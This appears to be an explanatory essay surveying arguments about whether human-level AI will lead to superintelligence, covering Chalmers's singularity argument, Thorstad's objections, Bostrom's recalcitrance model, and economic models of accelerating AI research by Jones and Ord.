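The main argument for the first premise starts from brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to approximate its patterns of behaviour. The argument's premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulation would be an AI. The conclusion is that, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

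The claim that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws, is a view about minds, though biology supports it because every other organ appears to be a machine. The claim that people will be able to emulate the brain within centuries is an uncertain empirical prediction. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex for this. In response, Chalmers guessed that by 2100 scientists will be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and how these connections change. He allowed a second century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall organisation, and a third for the body and its environment. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and did not claim that they were science.

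The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, all the beings who wondered about it would live on planets where it did evolve, so our own existence does not show that evolving intelligence is easy. The intelligence of octopuses is better evidence, because it evolved separately from ours and we would be here to ask the question whether or not octopuses were intelligent. Chalmers still takes the evolutionary argument seriously, but after this objection he gave it a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation.

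Neither argument depends on a particular AI technology, which was an advantage in 2010, when Chalmers thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He listed machine learning as one possible route among several, and warned that every method so far had led to optimistic predictions and then disappointment. Today, existing systems are more relevant evidence than the prospects of emulation. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as human-level AI, which they define as matching a median human on most cognitive tasks. They report fairly broad agreement that current methods are insufficient. The missing abilities include learning continually after training and making robust decisions in interactive environments. If the deadline is centuries away, it is much safer to assume that engineers will close such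 gaps than to assume that someone will find an unknown algorithm.

### Whether the machine has to understand anything

The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could behave like a person and still lack a mind. In Searle's best-known example, a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces fluent written answers without understanding them. Chalmers thinks that a faithful emulation of a brain would have a mind, but his argument does not depend on this. He stipulates that intelligence is measured by a system's behaviour, meaning its physical outputs, and its dispositions to behave. A machine that produced the inventions and strategies of a superintelligence would transform the world whether or not it understood them. Later steps of the argument also depend only on outputs, since a good chip design works equally well if its designer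 was unconscious.

The stipulation does not help against critics who deny that machines can produce the behaviour. Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following rules for manipulating symbols. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers answers both by widening AI to include artificial mechanisms that are not computers in the ordinary sense. Both critics allow that the brain may be a mechanism of some kind, and engineers could build an artificial one of the same kind.

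This reply has held up well against Dreyfus, since today's language models are neural networks, which do not work by following explicit rules for symbols. It also works against Penrose, but if he is right, engineers would first have to discover the physics of the brain's quantum processes and then build hardware that exploits it. We could infer little from progress with ordinary computers about how long this would take, and the resulting machine might not be as easy to copy or speed up as a program.

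Human-level AI may be impossible, even by the behavioural standard, if consciousness is non-physical, influences what people do, and has effects that no machine can reproduce. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism. He sees little evidence for this form but does not consider the question settled.

Three of the sceptical commentators thought AI would lack something essential to human intelligence. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought it would lack understanding, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen embodiment, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn culture. Chalmers replied that engineers can give a machine a body and place it among other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its surroundings, though this may take more resources. He also replied to Greenfield that the argument still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout. But if understanding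 is a matter of behaviour, the substitution changes nothing and does not address what Greenfield feared would be missing. If it is more than behaviour, the stipulation no longer applies, and Chalmers has to answer Searle's objection after all. It is safer to give the original reply, that a machine with superhuman outputs would matter even if it understood nothing.

### From human level to above it

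To support the second premise, Chalmers introduces the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, then by definition people can soon extend it to produce a more intelligent system. The remaining question is whether the method that first produces AI will be extendible.

Not every method of creating intelligence is extendible, meaning that improving the method produces greater intelligence. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence all the time, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Similarly, a better emulation of an average brain is only a more accurate copy of it. Brain emulation therefore gives the second premise no direct support, although it is the method that best supports the first. Chalmers argues that emulations would still help people find an extendible method, because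 researchers could run them faster or in large groups, modify them, and use them to learn how thinking works. He also expects that if AI is possible at all, a learning process or artificial evolution can produce it, and that people can extend either method.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a system more intelligent than humans would require complete knowledge of ourselves. Chalmers answered that machine learning and artificial evolution might take a route quite different from human intelligence, so their users would not need a full theory of human intelligence. Developers built today's language models without such a theory, which supports Chalmers on this point.

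The second premise is mostly an empirical bet. It is false if human intelligence is at or near the maximum, or if people can create intelligence up to their own level but no higher. Either would be a strange coincidence, as Chalmers says, but the gap between AI and AI+ is larger than the phrase "above human level" suggests. AI need only be as intelligent as an average person, while AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent person alive. A method could be extendible enough to produce a machine somewhat more intelligent than the average person and still not reach AI+.

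### From above human level to far above it

The third premise contains the intelligence explosion. Let AI₁ be the first machine more intelligent than its creator, and let δ be the difference between them. Each later machine in the series must be more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. If every machine in the series has the capacity to create such a successor, then, absent defeaters, the series has no last member by mathematical induction, and it reaches superintelligence after enough steps.

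The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition's requirement that every increase be at least δ. This defends the argument's logic, but the premise still needs support. In the earlier example of halving gains, AI₁ is 10 per cent better than its creator but its successor is only 5 per cent better than AI₁, so the series fails to meet the requirement at the first step after AI₁. To exclude such cases, Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, considers growth assumptions of this kind scientifically implausible. Whether gains shrink is an empirical question about how hard it is to design better minds.

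The thesis only has to hold until machines reach superintelligence. If each machine is 10 per cent more capable than the last and superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, 49 steps are enough. Each step would have to take about five months for all of them to fit into two decades. To support the claim that AI++ will come "soon after" AI+, Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain.

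A hundredfold increase in intelligence makes sense only on a scale that allows such multiples. Chalmers therefore also gives a version of the argument that does not refer to intelligence. It assumes that for some capacity *G*, such as programming ability, people can create systems with more *G* than they have, and systems with more *G* can create systems with proportionately more *G*. It also assumes that some capacity *H* that we care about, such as scientific reasoning, grows when *G* grows enough. If both assumptions hold and there are no defeaters, *G* explodes and *H* explodes with it.

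This version could also fail because programming ability might explode without much improving the ability to cure diseases, wage war or make peace. Chalmers leaves open how strongly these abilities are connected, but suspects that enough of the connections will hold to make an explosion interesting. He adds that *G* need not be correlated with *H* itself, as long as systems with more *G* are better at creating other systems that have *H*. For example, a brilliant programmer who knows no chemistry may be able to write a program that learns it. This indirect route helps more with abilities that a machine can acquire from existing data than with those that depend on slow experiments.

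The logician Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that AI can never produce AI++, because an ordinary computer cannot create a machine that solves problems beyond the reach of all ordinary computers. Chalmers replied that superintelligence does not require such a machine. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class despite huge differences in intelligence, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein is near the top of that class.

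An unnamed teacher raised a more instructive objection at a discussion in Berkeley. A superteacher is someone we have taught to teach better than every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is part of teaching, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. This argument has the same form as Good's, yet hardly anyone would expect such an explosion. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better teachers, and that the capacity of the human brain sets a limit. That limit may not apply to machines, because their designers can replace the hardware. The first problem might still apply, and we can only find out from evidence about AI design. Chalmers thought the success of his argument might depend largely on this issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries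 focused on it.

### Faster machines and more of them

McDermott accepted that there might be hundreds of AI+ systems but doubted that AI++ was possible. Chalmers asked him to imagine a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He argued that even if such a being contained no algorithm better than a human genius, it would still be far beyond us, "if not human:mouse, than at least human:dog".

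Muehlhauser and Salamon developed this line of thought in their 2012 paper, arguing that human-level AI would probably soon lead to vastly superhuman AI because digital minds have advantages that brains lack. One is speed. Nerve fibres carry signals at roughly a hundred metres per second at most, while electronic signals travel at a large fraction of the speed of light, and a program can move to a faster computer when one becomes available. Another is that anyone with enough hardware can copy a trained program, whereas each human expert needs decades of upbringing and training. Researchers, or the program itself, can also change one part of a digital mind and measure the effect, which nobody can do with a living brain.

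Speed and copying follow from ordinary facts about computers, whether or not the proportionality thesis is true, provided that human-level AI is software and there is enough hardware to run it. Editability is less certain to help, because someone who can change a program may not know which changes would improve it. A neural network consists of billions of numbers whose individual roles are mostly unknown.

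Genewein and colleagues add that identical systems can directly share what they learn, without putting it into words. They also estimate what copies would cost to run. If better chips and algorithms continue to cut the cost of a fixed AI workload by at least a factor of four each year, computing that costs $1 billion today would cost at most about $250,000 in six years and $1,000 in ten. On this trend, if the first human-level AI is very expensive to run, it would not stay expensive for long. The estimate extrapolates recent trends and applies only to workloads that machines can already do.

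How close AI could get to superintelligence through more copies and higher speed depends on the definition. Under the high standard set by Genewein and colleagues, a system has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it has to do so in a tenth of the time or less. If the group has 20,000 experts, then 20,000 copies of an expert-level system, each running at ten times human speed, would put in as much working time in one year as the group does in ten. Outperforming the group would require more copies or better coordination, but no copy would have to be better than a human expert at anything.

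By other definitions this would not be superintelligence. Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes organisations, and Chalmers does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence. Working time is also an imperfect measure of what a group can achieve. If each step of a problem depends on the previous result, only greater speed helps, not more copies. Human groups benefit from their members' differences, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical language models could benefit in the same way.

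### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time. The simplest is to continue with larger models, more data and more computing power. So far, performance has improved fairly predictably as these increased. But developers may run out of high-quality human text later this decade. Training today's models on text written by other models can make them worse, though human-level systems might be able to generate better data through simulations and search. More computing power also does little for problems in which the number of possibilities grows too fast to search, without a better search method. Investment, energy and chip production would also have to keep growing, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

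Researchers might instead find a different kind of AI, with a new architecture or training procedure that needs much less data or energy. Such discoveries are most likely when the current approach stops improving, because people will look hardest for them then. The obstacle is mainly a lack of knowledge, since nobody can extrapolate a trend in ideas that people have not had yet.

A third possibility is that many human-level systems together form something superintelligent, just as a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. Developers could design such a group deliberately, or it could grow out of a market in which AI systems buy and sell services. The systems could exchange information much faster than people do, so an AI chief executive might talk to every employee directly, without layers of management. But a larger group spends more effort on coordination,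 and one persuasive error could spread through all its members. Genewein and colleagues add that researchers poorly understand how abilities emerge in such groups.

The remaining route is recursive self-improvement, which in their account involves more than AI systems writing better code for their successors. AI systems can also produce data, proofs and tools that later systems learn from, and they can divide work among specialists and use the resources this saves to support more specialists. The process could stall if nobody can evaluate improvements as fast as the systems propose them. Running experiments and manufacturing better chips also take time, even when the researcher is a fast program.

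Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count, but they treat the size of each obstacle as an open research question. They list several ways superintelligence could come about, but the list does not show that any of them will succeed.

Superintelligence does not logically require an intelligence explosion. If human researchers completed one of the 49 steps of 10 per cent each year, by building larger models and occasionally finding a new method, their machine would be a hundred times as capable after 49 years, even though machines had not improved machines and the rate of progress had never risen. An intelligence explosion could also stop short of superintelligence, if automated research compressed ten years of progress into one and then ran out of improvements while machines were still worse than people in several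 important domains.

The statement "if there is AI+, there will be AI++" can therefore be true even if Chalmers's reason for it is false. Refuting the intelligence explosion removes the main reason to expect superintelligence soon after AI+, but leaves open that it will be built later. The economist Robin Hanson thought Chalmers's conclusion too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rise by three points a decade, which adds up to 90 points in three hundred years and would produce AI+ at best. Cultural development may be more powerful, but he saw little reason to expect it to produce AI++ within centuries either. Without an explosion, the date of superintelligence depends on how fast and for how long people can keep adding researchers, chips and electricity.

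## Whether self-improvement would accelerate

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends on the growth premise, which is that each round of self-improvement makes the next one easier or larger, so that progress accelerates. Someone can accept that people will build superhuman machines and still reject this premise.

Acceleration here means a rising percentage growth rate. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 in successive years gains more each year, but its growth rate stays at 100 per cent. Growth at a constant rate is exponential, and it can be slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years if the quantity doubles every two years. Most authors who model an intelligence explosion therefore assume that the growth rate rises as the machines improve.

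### Chalmers's thesis and Bostrom's ratio

Chalmers supports the growth premise with his proportionality thesis, under which gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation takes equally long, exactly proportionate gains produce exponential growth at a constant rate. The growth rate rises only if the gains become more than proportionate or the generations become shorter.

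Chalmers supports the thesis briefly, by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He says that a relatively small difference in design ability led to a large difference in what they designed, "the difference between a computer and nothing of importance". Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Even if the thesis was true then, it could fail after many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but did not design computers. Chalmers could restate the thesis in terms of design ability, but Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and nobody has shown that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. These objections defeat Chalmers's evidence but leave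 open whether the thesis is true.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom breaks the problem into two quantities. Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one more unit. The rate of improvement is the ratio of the two:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

If the system does its own design work, *O* rises with its intelligence *I*. If recalcitrance is constant, d*I*/d*t* is then proportional to *I*, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also falls as 1/*I*, d*I*/d*t* is proportional to *I*², and intelligence reaches infinity at a definite date. In Bostrom's example, human designers contribute a constant effort *c*, which alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system's own effort starts out equal to theirs. Then d*I*/d*t*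 = (*c* + *I*)*I*, so intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

The ratio holds by definition, so the argument depends on the claim that recalcitrance falls. Bostrom derives this claim from Moore's law. If the capacity of computer systems has doubled every 18 months while people made a roughly constant effort, each additional unit of capacity has become easier to gain. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. According to the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, the research effort needed to double chip density rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad also denies that the intelligence of computers doubled along with their capacity. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

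Bostrom offers other reasons to expect that systems near the human level would be easy to improve. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation so that it ran faster, train a system on the whole Library of Congress, or buy more hardware. A single software insight might supply everything missing, or a system might become general enough to work on its own improvement. Thorstad finds the first few suggestions plausible but says they would not sustain an intelligence explosion, and Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns from improvements to emulations. Thorstad says the other suggestions restate the hope for an explosion and add no evidence that one will happen. Thorstad is right that one-off gains do not show acceleration, but they could still produce a large jump in ability, which may be enough for some predictions.

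Recalcitrance also depends on the scale chosen for intelligence. If capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, recalcitrance is falling when intelligence is measured by capacity, but constant when it is measured by the logarithm of capacity. The more recent models avoid this problem by using software efficiency instead of intelligence.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad argues that the growth premise is an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is improbable before we look at the specific evidence, and so needs extraordinary evidence. He points out that fast growth often slows. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model projected that it would become infinite in 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

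Thorstad and Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, disagree about how unusual accelerating growth is. Harris (2024), in *Summary*, condensed Thorstad's paper for an online forum, where Sevilla commented that accelerating growth had been the norm for most of human history. Thorstad replied that the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen was exponential, and that moving from a slower to a faster steady rate is not continuous acceleration. Over the very long run, the evidence favours Sevilla. As Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the growth rate of the world's population had risen roughly in proportion to the population's size over the last million years. But growth later slowed, which supports Thorstad's warning against assuming that such a trend will continue.

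Thorstad's best-supported reason for doubting that self-improvement would accelerate is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish that are easiest to catch go first. In the 1950s drug companies obtained more than forty American approvals per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, but in the 2000s they obtained less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems themselves, not the people working on them. He allows a partial exception for the growing body of knowledge that researchers must master, which machines may find easier to learn.

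Bottlenecks are a separate obstacle. Suppose engineers can cut nine-tenths of a program's running time to almost nothing but cannot shorten the remaining tenth. The program will never run more than ten times as fast. Thorstad thinks many parts of self-improvement are bottlenecks of this kind. Better hardware, for example, requires mines, factories and power stations, and machines are unlikely to make all of them work thousands of times faster overnight.

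He also cites physical limits, again using Moore's law. The narrowest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser circuits tend to overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits matter most for an intelligence explosion that depends on better chips. They do not directly prevent one in which machines improve software on existing chips, although every algorithm's efficiency also has a limit.

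Thorstad's remaining reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. Neil Thompson and his colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

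This reason depends heavily on the scale, as the chess result shows. Researchers rate chess programs in Elo points, and Ord explains that an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly on the Elo scale, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. The finding by Thompson and his colleagues therefore does not establish whether intelligence grows linearly or exponentially. It does show that an argument for an explosion cannot simply assume that doubling computing power doubles intelligence.

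### How research can speed up while ideas get harder to find

Sevilla's main objection to Thorstad was that standard economic models allow explosive growth even when returns to research diminish strongly. Thorstad agreed that diminishing returns are not decisive, and said he was asking for an argument strong enough to overcome them. A 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones shows what such an argument would have to establish.

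Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. In the Jones model, efficiency improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and describes how much additional researchers help. If λ is 0.5, for example, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 41 per cent, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. The exponent β describes how fast ideas become harder to find. It is above zero if Thorstad is right that research becomes less productive as it proceeds.

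If the number of researchers stays fixed, the percentage growth rate is proportional to *A*^(−β), so *A* keeps rising but at a falling percentage rate. In Jones's original account, technology grew exponentially because the population, and with it the number of researchers, grew exponentially.

Now suppose AI systems can do all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord writes this as *L* = *CA*, where *C* is the available computing power. Substituting it into Jones's equation gives

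d*A*/d*t* = δ*C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β).

With *C* fixed, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each doubling of efficiency doubles the research workforce, which multiplies its output by 2^λ, but also makes a given percentage improvement 2^β times as hard. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, slows if β is greater, and is exponential if they are equal. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that such a runaway feedback loop could start without additional chips.

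The same condition can be expressed with the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When research effort grows steadily, *r* equals λ/β in the Jones model. Growth therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1. (Ord uses the letter *r* for the whole exponent 1 + λ − β, which is also above 1 exactly when growth accelerates, but has a different value.)

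Evidence of diminishing returns is not enough to refute the growth premise, because progress can still accelerate if returns diminish more slowly than the research workforce grows. Thorstad's own example of Moore's law illustrates this. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the yearly research effort rose eighteenfold, or by a little more than four doublings. Dividing 21 by four gives an *r* of about 5. Chip research had become much harder, but if every doubling of chip density had also doubled the research workforce, progress would have accelerated steeply. However, a denser chip does not supply chip researchers, and chip factories need capital as well as ideas. We also cannot infer *r* for AI software from this calculation.

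Small differences between λ and β can lead to very different futures. Let ε = λ − β and let efficiency start at 1, with an initial growth rate that would double it in a year if the rate stayed constant. Writing *g* for this rate, which is ln 2 or about 0.69 a year, the solution is

*A*(*t*) = (1 − ε*gt*)^(−1/ε)

when ε is not zero, and *A*(*t*) = 2^*t* when it is. The table gives the efficiency for three values of ε.

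| Time in years | ε = −0.2 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 32 | 370 |
| 7 | 30 | 128 | 44 million |
| about 7.21 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

With ε = 0.2, the equation makes efficiency infinite at 1/(ε*g*), or about 7.21 years. No program can do useful work with zero computation, so something the equation leaves out must slow progress before then, and that date is only the latest at which the model can still apply. If the column for ε = 0.2 is right for only five years, efficiency still rises by a factor of 370 in that time.

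In the table, efficiency rises thirtyfold in seven years even when ε is negative and growth is slowing, so progress can be fast without accelerating. However, these figures all assume that efficiency doubles in the first year, and the Jones model does not determine the initial growth rate.

### Copies, experiments and other limits on research

The step from human to machine labour assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run on the same chips, and that doubling AI researchers is worth as much as doubling human ones. *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) defends the singularity hypothesis against Thorstad and other critics. A reader of the draft questioned the assumption about machine labour, pointing out that doubling a language model's thinking time does not make its answers twice as good, and that a second copy of a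 model brings no new training or background.

Kirk-Giannini answered that copies would work on different tasks in parallel, so the accuracy of a single answer is the wrong comparison. He imagined a laboratory that could duplicate Ava, one of its best engineers. Her copies would start with identical knowledge, but they could retrain and develop new ideas. If the laboratory hired more people instead, it would have to accept less and less talented applicants. The reader accepted that a few copies of Ava might be as useful as he said, but expected a company staffed only by Avas to share all her blind spots.

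The model can include both points. If the effective number of researchers grows as *A*^γ, growth accelerates when γλ exceeds β, or equivalently when *r* exceeds 1/γ. Kirk-Giannini is confident that γ is close to 1. If γ is only one half, *r* must exceed 2. Shared blind spots may become serious only when there are many copies, so an experiment with ten copies may be weak evidence about a million. Shared blind spots could also reduce λ, which economists have estimated from groups of people with different ideas.

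The model also treats research as if it required only labour. Researchers also need chips to run experiments and data to train on, and Cunningham and colleagues therefore allow the strength of the feedback to change as AI improves. They use elasticities, an elasticity being the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1 per cent. In their baseline model, existing efficiency affects further progress directly and also through the capabilities of the AI systems that do research. The direct effect is one elasticity, and the indirect effect is the product of two, from efficiency to capability and from capability to further progress. Progress accelerates by itself when the two effects add up to more than 1. In the Jones model with AI labour, the direct effect is 1 − β and the indirect effect is λ, so the condition is again λ > β.

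Thorstad's bottlenecks reduce the indirect effect. Twice as many AI researchers cannot run twice as many experiments on a fixed number of chips unless they find ways to use less compute per experiment. As software improves, the shortage of experiments may matter more, and the sum may fall below 1. Self-improvement can therefore accelerate for some time and then slow down. If capabilities are close to a ceiling, efficiency could keep accelerating while capabilities do not.

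Some of Thorstad's critics think he overstates the problem because one input can often replace another. A commenter on Harris's summary noted that developers who run out of data can use computing power to generate more, or look for algorithms that learn from less. This is a good reply where such substitutes exist, but it does not help with an indispensable input, like the remaining tenth of the program's running time. Nobody can list in advance all the inputs that AI research will need.

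If machines speed up nine-tenths of the work enormously, research as a whole could become almost ten times as fast, despite the bottleneck in the remaining tenth. Ord considers a constant tenfold speed-up dangerous, because it would bring a decade of human-only progress every year without changing the shape of the growth curve. It would already be an intelligence explosion in GovAI's sense. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak from a strong version of the singularity hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is almost as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments in its favour and faces weaker objections. Thorstad's paper concentrates on sustained acceleration over many orders of magnitude, and much of his argument against it does not rule out a large but limited speed-up.

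The Jones model with AI labour also falls short of an intelligence explosion in that, as Ord points out, it describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour. The machines become cheaper to run and more numerous, but not more intelligent. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and presumably would where that helped more. Someone who doubts that any number of human-level researchers would amount to superintelligence can accept the calculation and still ask for a further argument.

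### Walsh's objections

In 2016, the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that runaway growth in their intelligence would follow. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives several reasons, including one from computational complexity, the study of how much computation different problems require. Some problems need so many steps that faster machines hardly help. If a problem of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps, a computer a million times faster can handle a problem only about 20 units larger in the same time. For algorithms whose running time grows even faster, exponential improvements in computers help very little, and no ordinary computer can solve an undecidable problem, however fast it is.

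The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had made many of the same points, but found them less convincing on reflection. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), he replies that a superintelligence does not have to solve undecidable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. Walsh acknowledges that complexity theory is mostly about worst cases and that AI programs often find good approximate solutions, although he adds that there are limits to how good these can be. Walsh's objection would refute the growth premise if finding better AI methods were itself intractable, but no one has shown that it is. If AI research does become rapidly harder, this will show up as a large or rising β.

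Walsh also warns that the gains may keep halving, in which case their total stays below a fixed limit. Yampolskiy answers that gains can shrink and still add up to infinity, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … This is correct, but the sum grows slowly. It passes 10 only after more than 12,000 terms, and 100 only after about 10⁴³. The series therefore shows that the total of diminishing gains need not have a limit, but an explosion requires more than that. Whether growth accelerates also depends on how quickly the steps follow one another.

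Walsh argued that being good at a task differs from being able to improve at it, and he considered this one of his strongest arguments. People find it much easier to learn a particular skill than to become better at learning in general. Similarly, deep learning had made computers better at recognising speech, but human researchers had worked out every improvement to deep learning itself. Yampolskiy replies that a system superior to humans in all domains would also be superior in AI research, but he calls this objection of Walsh's probably the strongest because nobody knew whether a superintelligence could improve intelligence further. Ord reports that AI systems have since found faster methods of multiplying matrices and written code for their successors. Walsh's observation about deep learning therefore now needs qualification, though AI can help with AI research without strengthening the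 feedback enough for progress to accelerate.

### The time for one cycle

In the Jones model, improvement is continuous, so better software immediately starts producing still better software. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time each cycle of this feedback loop takes the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, a date at which the curve goes to infinity.

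In the continuous case, suppose *A* grows at some rate d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), with *f* always positive. The time needed to gain a small amount d*A* is d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the time needed to climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity is

*t** = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity.

If the integral is finite, there is an asymptote at *t**. For *f*(*A*) = *A*^(1+ε), the integral is finite whenever ε is positive, so accelerating growth in models of this form always reaches infinity in finite time.

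Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. If *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of *A*, so growth is faster than exponential. But because the integral is infinite, *A* stays finite at every date. It grows as a double exponential, meaning that its logarithm grows exponentially. Such growth could occur if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers rose. Among continuous models this is a narrow intermediate case, and a small amount of duplicated work or exhaustion of ideas could make growth slower than this.

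Self-improvement that happens in discrete cycles can keep accelerating without reaching infinity at any finite date. If a system's capability *A* starts at 1 and grows continuously according to d*A*/d*t* = *A*², it goes to infinity after one unit of time. If the system instead completes one cycle per unit of time and adds *A*² to *A* in each cycle, the successive values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but *A* is finite at every date because only finitely many cycles have finished and each one added a finite amount. This remains true however large the improvements become, as long as the time per cycle has a minimum above zero.

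The same correction applies to the earlier example. With ε = 0.2 and continuous improvement, *A* was about 44 million after seven years. If improvements arrive once a year and each adds *A*^1.2, *A* still doubles in the first year but is only about 1,000 after seven. Monthly cycles would bring the result much closer to the continuous one for the first few years. Ord thinks the relevant cycles range from decades (developing a successor to today's most advanced method of printing chips) to months (training a model) to seconds (changing the software around the model). But the shortest cycles improve only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements quickly.

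Growth can have an asymptote only if infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time. The generation times (how long each cycle takes) must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Cycles that take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on all finish within two years. Cycles that take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total time grows without limit, so they cannot produce an asymptote. Ord proves that growth with discrete cycles reaches infinity at a definite date if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite sum.

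*A* can have an asymptote even if the improvements do not get larger. Yampolskiy's slow series, in which cycle *n* adds only 1/*n* to *A*, is enough if the cycles shorten quickly enough. But to gain 100 units this way, the system would have to complete about 10⁴³ cycles, nearly all of them far shorter than any physical process could be. Real cycles include running experiments and training models, and Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers can shorten them to anywhere near zero. He expects growth rates to rise while machines replace people and the cycles become shorter, then to settle at a very high but constant level, and finally to fall as AI approaches some limit. In this scenario, the growth premise is true for a while, but *A* never comes near infinity.

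His result also affects how to interpret data. If an AI system's capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after, and the pattern continued, capability after t months would be roughly proportional to e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Someone using the standard equation might instead conclude that it was heading for infinity. Even a measure that does reach infinity need not indicate an impressive ability. The average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes, but this means only that it is 100 per cent reliable on the tasks in question.

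### Concepts and measurable quantities

Some of the disagreement can be resolved without new data. Diminishing returns do not rule out acceleration, and better designers do not guarantee it, because a positive β can be smaller or larger than λ. Thorstad and his critics also disagree partly because they are arguing about claims of different strength.

Researchers can try to measure the quantities that determine whether the growth premise is true of actual AI research. They can compare how much teams of different sizes achieve to help estimate λ, and how much work successive doublings of efficiency have required to help estimate β. They can also test what additional copies of an AI researcher contribute, and find out which parts of the work still need people or slow experiments. Ord suggests that governments require the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

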